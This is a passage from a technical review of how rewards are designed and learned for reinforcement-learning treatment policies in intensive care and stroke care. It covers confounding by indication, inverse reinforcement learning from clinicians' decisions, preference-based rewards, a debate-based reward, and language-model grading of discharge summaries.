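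Adjustment doesn't always change the result so much. In *What matters during a hypotensive episode*, an analysis of 3,163 MIMIC-II patients, the odds of death were 2.86 times as high with vasopressors as without them, and still 2.44 times as high after adjustment for each patient's estimated chance of receiving the drugs. The researchers speculated that vasopressors may benefit only some patients, but incomplete adjustment seems at least as likely an explanation.

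Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, used simulated patients to test how accurate a severity score has to be. They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than one who survived. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In their simulations, sicker patients were more likely to receive a treatment that had no effect on mortality.

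When the score was 0.70, about half of the simulated studies of 1,000 patients found statistically significant harm under mild confounding, and nearly 90% did under strong confounding. All of the studies of 10,000 patients did, because the larger sample made the wrong answer more precise. A score of 0.76 was generally enough to prevent this false finding. But in a population where most patients would clearly live and a few would clearly die, large studies with strong confounding needed a score of 0.85. Even a treatment that cut a typical patient's risk of death from 35% to 30% looked harmful on average once the score fell below about 0.70.

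The best general severity scores exceed these thresholds in mixed intensive care populations, but Sjoding and colleagues warn that they are less accurate in some patient groups. The standard sepsis state has 48 variables and may do better than a single score, but it still omits whatever the doctor noticed and did not record. A reporting guideline for drug studies, *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, notes that the bias is hard to assess because it depends on a prognosis formed in one doctor's mind.

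Confounding by indication is only one influence on what a policy recommends. On its own, it should teach programs to withhold vasopressors, yet the AI Clinician recommended them more often than doctors gave them. Small samples and the choice of learning method can push a policy toward recommending them.

### A policy that seemed to beat stroke doctors

Rhee tested how much of a policy's apparent success could come from prognosis. The study used data from 44,894 patients with ischemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery, at 20 South Korean hospitals. In the acute phase and again at discharge, the program chose among six strategies, mostly combinations of statins and drugs that prevent clots. Rhee tried five families of offline learning methods and 14 rewards, though not in every combination, and used conservative Q-learning for the main tests.

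The standard reward was based on the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which rates disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). It equaled the negative of that score divided by 6, minus 0.3 if the patient died or plus 0.1 if the score was 0 or 1. It also included a step reward for early improvement, but about 80% of patients lacked the necessary measurement. A second version subtracted 0.2 if the patient's neurological condition clearly worsened within 72 hours.

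With the second version, fitted Q-evaluation estimated the learned policy's value at 0.0101 above the doctors', with a p-value of 0.0002. That gain is much smaller than 0.167, the equivalent of one point on the Rankin scale, which Rhee takes as the smallest clinically important difference. But the result was statistically strong enough for a paper to report that the policy outperformed doctors.

Rhee then removed predicted prognosis from the reward, in four steps:

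1. Train a model to predict each patient's three-month Rankin score from 743 features, leaving out the treatments.
2. Make each prediction with a model trained on other patients, so that a patient's own outcome cannot influence it.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score, and use minus the difference, divided by 6, as the new final reward.
4. Train a new policy on this reward and evaluate it again.

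Suppose one patient has a predicted score of 4 and ends at 3, while another has a predicted score of 1 and ends at 2. The standard reward is −0.50 for the first and −0.33 for the second, so the second patient's treatment looks better. Subtracting each patient's predicted reward changes these to +0.17 and −0.17, which reverses the order. Rhee treated early worsening the same way, by subtracting its predicted probability.

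| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% confidence interval | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 | 0.048 |
| Standard, prognosis subtracted | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 | 0.132 |
| With penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 | 0.0002 |
| With penalty, prognosis subtracted from both parts | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 | 0.001 |
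| Disability at one year, prognosis subtracted | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 | 0.843 |

The one-year repeat, with 35,744 of the patients, is the most convincing comparison because its final rewards differ only in whether Rhee subtracted the average score or each patient's predicted score. In the three-month rewards, according to the published formulas, Rhee also dropped the extra terms for death and good recovery when subtracting prognosis, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction.

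Rhee also tried subtracting prognosis from the final reward but not from the penalty for early worsening. The learned policy then scored 0.0065 below the doctors. The two corrections evidently interact, so it is hard to say how much of the original gain each removed.

### What the subtraction corrects

With perfect estimates, subtracting a prediction fixed at admission would change neither the best policy nor its gain over doctors. The subtraction changes a patient's return by the same amount whatever treatment follows, much like the initial potential in potential-based shaping. The apparent gain disappeared because the estimates were wrong.

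The policy's state had 421 features, while the prognosis model used 743. Subtracting the prediction therefore adjusted for differences between patients that the state did not capture. It may also have helped where the state contained the relevant information but the neural network had not learned to use it.

The appendix gives a reason to doubt this correction. Rhee describes the larger set of features as available at admission, but mentions removing only the treatments to form the 743. The variables removed to form the 421 include disability at discharge, length of stay and where the patient went next, so the larger set may still contain them. If the prognosis model used disability at discharge, that was reasonable for judging the discharge prescription but a mistake for judging the acute treatment, because any benefit already visible at discharge would have been subtracted along with the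 prognosis.

### Why the bias flatters the policy

Confounding by indication usually makes a treatment look harmful in ordinary studies, but in Rhee's study it made the learned policy look good. The example of the useless drug shows how both can happen. A program trained on those records would recommend the drug to nobody. An evaluation without data on severity would then predict that 16% of patients would die under this policy, because 16% of untreated patients died. Under the doctors, 25% died (50 of 200). The policy would therefore appear to save nine patients in every hundred, although the drug has no effect.

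The bias can also make a treatment look good if doctors give it mostly to healthier patients. The program then recommends it to everyone and again seems to improve on the doctors. In both cases, an evaluation that uses the same reward and state repeats the error.

Statins may be an example. In Rhee's study, women aged 75 and over had the most severe strokes and received statins least often. A separate comparison of patients with and without statins found an apparent benefit that shrank by 75% after the subtraction. That figure is uncertain because an appendix reports a far smaller benefit before the subtraction for the same patients.

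### The sensitivity check that missed it

Researchers often use an E-value to judge whether an unrecorded factor could explain a result. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that the factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole effect. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the E-value for vasopressin was 1.24, so a fairly weak factor would be enough to explain the effect. The E-value for Rhee's policy was 18.37, which would normally be very reassuring.

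Rhee argues that the check failed because it is meant to detect unrecorded causes, whereas here recorded severity entered through the reward. This argument is only partly convincing. Prognosis in the reward can bias a comparison only if patients whom the program does not distinguish had different prognoses and received different treatments. That is ordinary confounding by indication. A sound E-value should cover the part due to features missing from the state, but it would not cover a network's failure to use the features it had.

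The calculation is a simpler explanation. An E-value requires a risk ratio, but Rhee had a difference in policy value. Rhee converted this gain to a risk ratio by dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential, and acknowledges that the method is non-standard. The resulting E-value depends on the estimate's precision as well as its size, so more data can raise it without reducing confounding. Under other assumptions about the standard error, the same gain has an E-value of 36 or 302. The failure of this version is little evidence against E-values based on real risk ratios.

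### How far the stroke result carries over

The study concerns stroke and involves only two decisions, compared with 18 steps in the sepsis task. Almost all of the state's features (98.3%) were nearly identical at both steps, so the program had little change over time to learn from. Most patients also had mild strokes and received care that followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. Rhee applied the subtraction only to conservative Q-learning.

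The subtraction can also remove some true benefit, because the features that predict a patient's outcome also predict the treatment. Rhee estimates the loss at no more than 27%, based on how well the features predict who received a statin. Correcting for a 27% loss raises the three-month gain from +0.0033 to +0.0045, which is still less than 3% of a clinically important difference. But the estimate assumes treatment did not affect any of the features, so it would not cover the possible problem with disability at discharge.

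Intensive care would be harder because a patient's severity on the second day influences that day's doses but is also partly a result of the first day's treatment. Subtracting the prognosis at admission would leave the later confounding in place, but updating the prognosis each day would remove some of the treatment effect that the program is supposed to learn.

### How a learned reward absorbs the bias

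A reward learned from comparisons between patients can have the same bias. Suppose a reward model is trained on pairs drawn from the 200 patients in the first example, with one patient in each pair who survived and one who died. Of the patients who died, 68% had received the drug, compared with 44% of the survivors. If the model scores treatments without data on severity, it will fit these comparisons best by giving the drug a negative reward.

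A penalty on a drug in the learned reward is harder to correct than a biased Q-value. With a survival reward, data from a randomized trial would correct the Q-value by showing that the drug makes no difference to survival. With the learned reward, the program would still avoid the drug after training on the same data, because the reward itself penalizes the drug.

The problem is a form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for cases where this happens during reward learning. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it with simulated robots. They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known reward, trained a reward model on them, and trained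 a robot to maximize the learned reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The model therefore rewarded moving the spoon further in that direction, and the robot carried it past the mouth towards the back of the head. In all three tasks, the faulty behavior came from the learned reward, which scored it above the correct behavior.

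In another experiment, closer to the problem of unrecorded severity, Tien and colleagues hid the position of the food from the reward model, although the comparisons it learned from depended on that position. The success rate of a robot trained on the learned reward fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. Without the food's position, the reward model gave more weight to features that had no bearing on the true reward, such as a joint angle. In a hospital, a reward model that lacks a record of severity could give weight to the dose in the same way, since the dose tends to rise with severity.

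These robots could move into situations that the training data did not cover, and much of the damage happened there. Conservative offline learning limits that kind of failure, but it would not prevent a biased reward from favoring the lower of two doses that doctors commonly use.

Comparisons between patients also reflect differences in how sick they already were, because the patients have no shared starting point. Comparisons between chatbot answers usually avoid this problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that people usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so anything the prompt alone adds to the reward cancels out.

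Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested a reward with two causes, how truthful an answer was and how well it followed instructions. When they raised the correlation between these qualities in the training data from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar new examples fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on examples where the qualities conflicted fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. An ordinary test on held-out patients could likewise fail to detect a reward that does not separate the effects of severity and dose.

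The reward that Tan and colleagues learned from discharge summaries penalizes higher doses in patients with low SOFA scores. That penalty could reflect good medicine, confounding by indication, or both. Comparing only patients who had a similar predicted prognosis at admission could reduce the bias, but differences that only the doctors at the bedside could see would remain.

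## Learning the reward from clinicians' decisions and comparisons

Doctors find it hard to list everything they are trying to achieve. An intensive care doctor might say that vasopressors are for raising low blood pressure, and forget to mention that the dose should stay low. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez give this example in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* as a reason to use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward doctors seem to have been maximizing from what they did. Other methods learn a reward from judgments about which of two treatments, or two patients' courses, was better.

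### From choices to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning usually goes through these steps:

1. Assume that the doctors' recorded choices were nearly the best ones for some unknown reward.
2. Choose the features that the reward may depend on, such as blood pressure or dose, and give each a weight.
3. Work out how a program maximizing that reward would treat the patients.
4. Compare the result with the records, adjust the weights, and repeat until the two agree.
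5. Train a policy on the final reward.

*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* lists three requirements for learning a reward from doctors' recorded decisions. The decisions must be close to optimal, they must reflect one coherent reward, and there must be enough of them.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a standard way to do the matching. The program looks for a reward under which simulated patients have the same average features as the recorded ones. Many patterns of treatment pass that test, so the method takes the most random of them, which avoids assuming anything that the averages don't show. The probability of a trajectory τ then rises with its total reward:

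P(τ) ∝ exp(w · φ(τ))

Here φ(τ) is the list of features added up over the trajectory, and w holds their weights. (If patients' responses are uncertain, the formula also includes the probability of each response.) The program starts from arbitrary weights and keeps correcting them:

w ← w + α [average φ in the records − average φ in the simulation]

If the simulated patients get more vasopressor than the recorded ones did, the weight on the dose falls, and the next simulation uses less.

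More than one reward can match the records. In the invented blood pressure example, half the patients reach 65 mmHg on the low dose and 90% on the high dose. The features are the chance of reaching 65 mmHg and the dose, which counts as 1 unit (low) or 2 (high). Suppose doctors gave 73% of these patients the low dose. By the formula, the reward for the low dose must then exceed that for the high dose by ln(73/27), or about 1.

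| | Reward A | Reward B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on the chance of reaching 65 mmHg | 0 | 5 |
| Weight on each unit of dose | −1 | −3 |
| Reward for the low dose | −1 | −0.5 |
| Reward for the high dose | −2 | −1.5 |
| Predicted share of patients on the low dose | 73% | 73% |
| Predicted share if the low dose works in 10% of patients and the high dose in all | 73% | 18% |

Under reward A, doctors want only to keep doses low, while under reward B they also want to correct blood pressure. Both rewards fit the records perfectly, but if a patient responds only to the high dose, a policy trained on A would give the low dose and a policy trained on B would give the high one.

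More varied patients would settle that question, but some ambiguity would remain. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, point out that infinitely many rewards lead to any given policy. Potential-based shaping alone generates infinitely many of them. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez add that raising every reward by 1 changes no decision, but this holds only if all trajectories have the same length. Otherwise, the extra reward at each step favors longer stays.

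### What doctors seem to aim for

Most inverse methods need to try out each candidate policy. In *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019), Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez developed a method that needs only records and applied it to vasopressors in sepsis. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez later studied low blood pressure, using 16,502 MIMIC-III patients, 30-minute steps and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Their program simulates a patient's next state by looking up similar recorded patients who got the same treatment. A neural network then classifies steps as simulated or recorded, and the program adjusts the reward until the two are hard to distinguish.

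The reward was limited to mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) to keep it readable. The program learned where to divide each measurement into low, medium and high, and assigned a reward to each of the 243 combinations. Only about 73 of these rewards were noticeably different from zero. The lowest rewards were for combinations of low blood pressure, low urine output and a fast heart rate.

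An intensive care doctor who reviewed the rewards agreed with the highest and lowest. The program had set the threshold for low blood pressure at about 47 mmHg, which was lower than he expected, but he suggested that doctors might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. He disagreed with some of the middle rewards, where creatinine outweighed blood pressure, because fluids and vasopressors do little for creatinine. The order of the middle rewards also changed between runs, while the highest and lowest stayed much the same.

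One doctor's agreement is a weak test here, since few doctors would defend low blood pressure and low urine output. The reward also depends only on the patient's measurements, so it cannot represent the goal in Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's own example, which is to keep the dose low. It also predicted doctors' choices less well than plain imitation did. A network that copied doctors agreed with them in 73.7% of steps, compared with 71.1% using an unrestricted learned reward and 64.4% using the readable one. The main disagreements were at high doses.

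### Equal weights fit almost as well

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) studied when doctors take patients off a ventilator and how much of the sedative propofol they give. They used 707 MIMIC-III admissions, left out patients who died, and divided each stay into 10-minute steps. The options at each step were ventilator on or off, each with four levels of propofol. Doctors had helped to define the seven terms of the reward, so only the weights were unknown.

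Feature matching failed, because the weights never settled. Yu and colleagues blamed features that depended on the length of the stay and on how often doctors inserted or removed the breathing tube, which in turn depended on such things as a shortage of intensive care beds. They switched to a Bayesian method, which rates each set of weights by how probable it makes the doctors' choices:

P(a | s, w) = exp(αQ_w(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ_w(s, a′))

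Q_w stands for the best Q-values under the weights w, and the sum runs over all the options. A larger α means that doctors pick the best option more consistently. The program moves through the possible weights in small steps and has to solve a reinforcement learning problem at each one. It ended with these:

| Term | Learned weight |
| --- | --- |
| Vital signs within the normal range | 0.26 |
| Sudden changes in vital signs (penalty) | 0.06 |
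| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Staying off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| Being off it without meeting the oxygen criteria (penalty) | 0.08 |
| Staying on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Going onto the ventilator (penalty) | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors prioritize stable vital signs and limiting extra time on the ventilator, but their comparison gives little support for this. A policy trained on the learned weights matched the doctors' combined decisions in 53.9% of test steps, and a policy trained with all seven weights equal matched them in 53.5%. It is therefore hard to tell from the records whether the doctors had clear priorities, so the ambiguity in the blood pressure example also appears in real data.

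The largest weight is also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues call its term a cost, but their printed formula adds it, so each further step on the ventilator earns 0.28 points and each further step off it earns 0.12. The results fit the formula better than the description. Under both the learned and the equal weights, staying on earns at least as much as staying off, and both policies matched the doctors' ventilator decisions in more than 99% of steps. Three randomly chosen sets of weights rewarded staying off more, and their policies matched in only 35% to 46% of steps. A reward for leaving patients on the ventilator predicts many of the recorded decisions well because, at 10-minute intervals, almost all of them leave the ventilator as it was, but doctors presumably don't want patients to stay on it.

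The learned policy matched clinicians' sedative doses most often, in 63.4% of steps, for patients who had needed the breathing tube more than once. It matched them least often, in 44.5% of steps, for patients whose single course of ventilation went well. Yu and colleagues called these cases the expert data, which the policy should have matched most closely.

### An inferred reward that disagrees with doctors

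Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, combined the Bayesian method with a neural network for the Q-values and applied it to 14,012 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis, using 1-hour steps. They chose features partly from data on deaths, using a decision tree to find the two measurements that mattered most for mortality. These were the oxygen pressure in the blood and the prothrombin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot. They added these to measurements from sepsis guidelines in various combinations, and the program fit the weights.

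| Changes that the reward depends on | Estimated mortality |
| --- | --- |
| SOFA and its short bedside version | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen and clotting time | 14.7% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Doctors' own treatment | 14.5% |

An estimated fall in mortality from 14.5% to 11.3% would be a large benefit, but the evidence for it is weak. Yu and Huang converted each policy's estimated return into a mortality rate using a curve derived from the recorded patients, among whom higher Q-values went with fewer deaths. Much of that relationship probably exists because healthier patients have higher Q-values, so a treatment that raises the estimated return may not lower the risk of death by as much as the curve implies.

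The learned policies also recommended about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than doctors gave. This is strange for inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the doctors were nearly optimal for the inferred reward. If they were, a policy that maximizes that reward should treat patients much as they did. Such a large difference means that either the reward does not explain the doctors' choices or the assumption was false and the doctors were far from optimal. Confounding by indication could also produce the lower doses. The reward may still be useful, but its usefulness would have to come from the data on deaths and the guidelines, since the doctors gave higher doses.

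### Habits, protocols and mistakes

A reward inferred from doctors' decisions will also reflect their habits. Suppose a hospital's protocol tells doctors to start norepinephrine whenever mean pressure falls below 65 mmHg. The inferred reward is likely to drop sharply at 65, whether or not that threshold matters to patients, and a policy trained on it would apply the protocol at other hospitals. Shortages can also affect the reward. If doctors discharge patients early because the unit is full, the inferred reward may favor early discharge.

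Imitation also limits what a policy can achieve. If the inferred reward makes the doctors' choices optimal, no other policy can score higher, even one that would be better for patients. The usual solution is to assume that doctors sometimes make mistakes. In the blood pressure example, a policy trained on reward A or B would give the low dose to all the original patients, including the 27% who got the high dose. This would be an improvement if the high doses were mistakes, but it would undertreat those patients if their doctors had seen something missing from the records, such as cold hands or a weak pulse.

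Bovenzi and colleagues tried to remove clinicians' mistakes before learning the final reward. They applied the maximum entropy method to two groups in MIMIC-IV, 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. After learning an initial reward, they scored each patient's treatment by how far its expected reward fell short of the best available option at each step. They dropped the half with the worst scores and learned the reward again. They reasoned that a trajectory with a few known mistakes probably contains others that nobody has noticed.

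The method treats the majority view as correct. If most doctors give too much fluid, it will drop the trajectories of patients whose doctors don't. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a clear consensus, and that an inaccurate first round could remove examples of good treatment. They found no detectable link between the dropped trajectories and death in hospital, in either group. That may mean that departing from the consensus did little harm, or that doctors had good reasons for doing so.

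The sepsis reward is also doubtful. In the 25 states with the highest rewards after pruning, patients were breathing 100% oxygen on average. Doctors reserve pure oxygen for patients who are struggling to breathe, so these are not healthy states. The average in the 25 worst states was almost as high, at 94%, which suggests a problem with the oxygen data or with how the researchers filled in missing readings. The reward for low blood pressure looks more sensible, with an average lactate of 2.0 mmol/L in the best states and 5.3 in the worst.

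One way to deal with these limits is to allow for many plausible rewards, as the admissible weights of Prasad and colleagues do, but those weights stay tied to past practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, looked for situations in which doctors make very different choices, traced what followed, and made recommendations only for those situations. Their method addresses the imitation limit more directly, because where doctors disagree, the records contain outcomes for more than one option. It still needs a way to judge which outcome is better, and the doctors' choices alone cannot provide one.

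### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons can supply that measure. Tan and colleagues note that learning from comparisons relaxes the assumption that doctors' decisions are nearly optimal. Someone only has to judge which of two courses of treatment was better, even if both contain mistakes.

The usual way to turn such judgments into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each trajectory a score, here its return R, and makes the probability of preferring A to B depend on the difference:

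P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Equal returns give a 50% probability that a judge prefers A, and a 2-point lead for A gives 88%. Each recorded judgment has a loss of −log P, where P is the probability of that judgment under the model. A program fits the reward by adjusting it to make the total loss small. If a judge preferred A but the current reward puts A 2 points behind, P is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Once the reward puts A 2 points ahead, P is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

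The size of the gap reflects how consistently doctors agree rather than how much the difference matters. Suppose 95% of doctors prefer a recovery without a mild rash to the same recovery with one, and 99.9% prefer survival to death. The model sets the gaps at 2.9 and 6.9 points, which makes death only about twice as bad as a rash. Correcting this requires comparisons that make doctors trade one harm against another.

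### Ranking imperfect treatment

Few hospitals have collections of such judgments, so Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, created rankings from ordinary records. They studied 12,305 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, and separately 1,601 patients with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. For sepsis, the procedure has five steps:

1. Label each recorded treatment step as poor or acceptable, using a rule written with clinicians.
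2. Train one policy to imitate the poor steps, and another to imitate the acceptable ones while avoiding the poor ones.
3. Create a middling policy by imitating an even mixture of the two.
4. Let all three choose treatments for a separate set of recorded patient states, and fit a reward that scores the good policy's choices above the middling ones and the middling ones above the poor ones. The main part of the loss is the Bradley-Terry formula.
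5. Train the final policy on this reward with deep Q-learning.

The program can learn from the ranking what makes one course of treatment better than another, as well as what doctors did, so it can in principle do better than any doctor in the records. This is the main reply to the objection that learned rewards only reproduce current practice. But the program can also extrapolate too far beyond the ranked courses. If those courses used 4, 3 and 2 liters of fluid, from worst to best, a reward that falls steadily with volume would fit this ranking but favor giving no fluid.

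Perera and colleagues tried two labeling rules. The first labels a step poor if SOFA rose, lactate rose to at least 4 mmol/L, and mean pressure ended outside the range of 70 to 80 mmHg. The second counts how many of three things went wrong: SOFA rose, lactate rose to above 2 mmol/L, or mean pressure fell to below 65 mmHg. It labels the step poor if the count is higher than average for similar patients. Comparing similar patients is fairer, because under the first rule only patients with high lactate can receive a poor label, so the labels introduce confounding by indication.

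These rules also bring back the problems of a hand-written reward, because the designer's judgments about SOFA, lactate and pressure are now in the labels instead of the reward. The count treats a one-point rise in SOFA as equal to a fall in pressure below 65 mmHg. Using SOFA also reintroduces the vasopressor loop, although the final policies showed no sign of it and recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

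The comparisons in the fourth step reveal little about which states are good for the patient. The three policies choose treatments for the same recorded states, so the patient's severity cancels out, as the prompt does when people compare chatbot answers. The network still assigns a value to each state, and deep Q-learning will steer patients towards states with high values, even where those values are accidental.

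For sepsis, Perera and colleagues estimated mortality at 11.9% with the comparative rule, 12.2% with the simpler one, 14.8% for a network trained on the SOFA and lactate reward of Raghu and colleagues, and 21.4% for doctors. Like Yu and Huang, they got these figures from the relationship between return and death among recorded patients. The importance-weighted evaluation of the better policy had an effective sample size of 860, about 2% of the 37,915 recorded treatment steps in the test set. The learned reward gave survivors higher totals than patients who died, although it was not trained on deaths. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since rising SOFA and lactate are signs of approaching death.

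### Rewarding treatments that win a debate

In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) applied comparisons to single decisions. They rewarded a policy for choosing treatments that are easy to justify with a few of the 44 measurements, so that a doctor could check the treatments without reading all 44.

At each step, the policy in training proposes one treatment and a baseline policy proposes another. Two debating programs then take turns to point to measurements in the patient's record, three each, in support of the two treatments. A judge model sees only those six measurements and scores both treatments, using the Bradley-Terry model. The policy earns 5 points if the judge prefers its treatment, loses 5 if the judge prefers the other, and gets 0 for a tie. A coefficient λ mixes this with a reward based on survival, SOFA and lactate:

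r = (1 − λ) × clinical reward + λ × debate reward

Sukovic and Radanovic tested this on 18,585 MIMIC-III patients. When the judge saw six randomly chosen measurements, it identified the preferred treatment 65% of the time. When a trained debater chose all six to support that treatment, the figure rose to nearly 90%. A harder test added an opponent trained to mislead the judge. The judge's accuracy was then about 85% if the debater had practised against an opponent, but only 38%, below chance, if the debater had practised alone. Practising against an opponent evidently taught the debaters to choose evidence that is hard to rebut.

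When the resulting policies disagreed with the baseline, the judge usually preferred the resulting policies. The estimated value of these policies for survival fell only slightly. Even a policy trained on the debate reward alone remained competitive.

Sukovic and Radanovic generated the comparisons behind these results without doctors, by pairing each recorded treatment with a random alternative and assuming that the judge always prefers the recorded one. "Justified" therefore means close to what doctors usually do, and the debate reward has the same limits as imitation. Random alternatives also make the comparisons easy. Twenty of the 25 options include a vasopressor, which most patients don't need at most steps, so a judge can often be right just by preferring the option without one. The judge learns little from such pairs about choosing between two reasonable doses, which is the choice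 a doctor would want help with.

The study's main contribution is a faster way to collect comparisons, since a doctor could judge six well-chosen measurements much more quickly than a full chart. Whether doctors would agree with one another, or with the judge model, is still unknown. Sukovic and Radanovic expect more variation with several raters and warn that people tend to accept weak arguments for conclusions they already believe. Tan and colleagues drew their comparisons from discharge summaries, so they didn't need to ask doctors for new judgments.

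## Learning the reward from discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital or dies there, a doctor writes a discharge summary that covers the illness, the treatment and the outcome. Hospitals therefore already have summaries for nearly every patient, and a reader can often tell from them how well the patient did. Tan and colleagues' method, Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR), uses a language model to grade these summaries, then learns a reward by comparing patients with different grades.

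### From a summary to a grade

The patients came from MIMIC-IV. All had sepsis, a discharge summary within 14 days of leaving intensive care, and an intensive care stay of 12 hours to 21 days. If a patient was in intensive care more than once during an admission, Tan and colleagues used only the last stay. This left 25,370 stays, and 3,877 of these patients (15.3%) died.

These rules leave out some informative cases. The 12-hour minimum removes the fastest deaths. Using only the last stay hides some premature discharges from intensive care, because if a patient gets worse on the ward and returns, the data contain only the second stay.

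The language model, GPT-OSS-120B, received no extra training for the task. It read the narrative parts of each summary, such as the hospital course and the patient's condition at discharge, but not the laboratory tables. A short header gave the SOFA score at the start, the length of the intensive care stay, and whether the patient was on dialysis at admission and at discharge. The prompt defined five trajectory quality scores.

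| Score | Patient's course |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Death after an abrupt collapse, often within 24 to 48 hours, possibly with something that doctors could have changed |
| 2 | Death after a long or expected decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting damage, such as new dependence on dialysis or a ventilator, or discharge to a hospice |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery and little lasting organ damage |

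The model also gave each summary a relevance score from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed about the treatment of sepsis. The prompt reserved scores of 0.90 and above for summaries that clearly described the care of sepsis or shock and its effect on the circulation. The model also had to justify the grade in at most 40 words and name a single dominant factor.

In the published example, a man with low blood pressure and low blood sugar briefly needed norepinephrine. Doctors found disease in several of his coronary arteries, placed two stents and sent him home. He got a quality score of 4 and a relevance score of 0.82. Most of his summary concerns his heart, and the justification suggests that he did not get a 5 because of chronic heart failure, which has little to do with how well doctors treated sepsis.

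### From grades to a reward

Tan and colleagues paired patients with different scores and treated the one with the higher score as preferred. The 25,370 stays could form more than 300 million pairs, so they took a sample. They then fitted the reward with a version of the Bradley-Terry loss. For a pair in which patient A has the higher score, the loss is

w × log(1 + exp(m − (R_A − R_B)))

R is a patient's return, here the plain sum of the rewards at each step. The weight w and the margin m both depend on the difference between the two scores, Δ:

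w = Δ × (relevance of A) × (relevance of B)

m = m₀ + αΔ

The designer chooses the constants m₀ and α. The weight makes a pair count more in training when its scores differ widely and both summaries are relevant. The margin sets how far apart the two returns should be. Without it, training would push less strongly for a wider gap between a death and a full recovery than between two neighboring scores.

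Suppose A has a score of 5 and a relevance of 0.9, while B has a score of 3 and a relevance of 0.8. The scores differ by 2, so the weight is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. If m₀ and α are both 0.5 (invented values), the margin is 1.5.

| Return of A minus return of B | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| −1 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 1.40 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.11 |

When the patients' returns differ by 1, the reward already ranks them correctly, but the loss is still large, so training continues to push the returns apart. A pair with scores of 5 and 4 and relevance scores of 0.5 each would have a weight of 0.25 and a margin of 1. If its returns also differed by 1, its loss would be 0.17, about an eighth as much.

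A small neural network computes the reward for each step from the 48 measurements in the patient's state and the levels of fluid and vasopressor. A further term in the loss penalizes large rewards. The summary is not an input, so the trained network can score patients who don't have one.

Tan and colleagues then clipped the most extreme rewards and applied tanh(r/c), which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. They say this preserves relative ordering, which is true of single steps apart from the clipped extremes, but not of returns. For example, with c set to 1, a patient with rewards of 3 and 0 has a higher total than one with 1.2 and 1.2 before the transformation (3.0 against 2.4), but a lower total after it (1.00 against 1.67). The policy they trained with conservative Q-learning could therefore favor a course that the original comparisons ranked lower.

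### Do doctors agree with the grades?

Three clinicians, all co-authors, independently graded 150 of the summaries using the same definitions. Tan and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Between clinicians | Between model and clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
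| Quality score: weighted kappa | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| Quality score: same score | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Quality score: within one point | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Relevance: weighted kappa | 0.684 | 0.661 |
| Relevance: same category | 51.8% | 48.7% |

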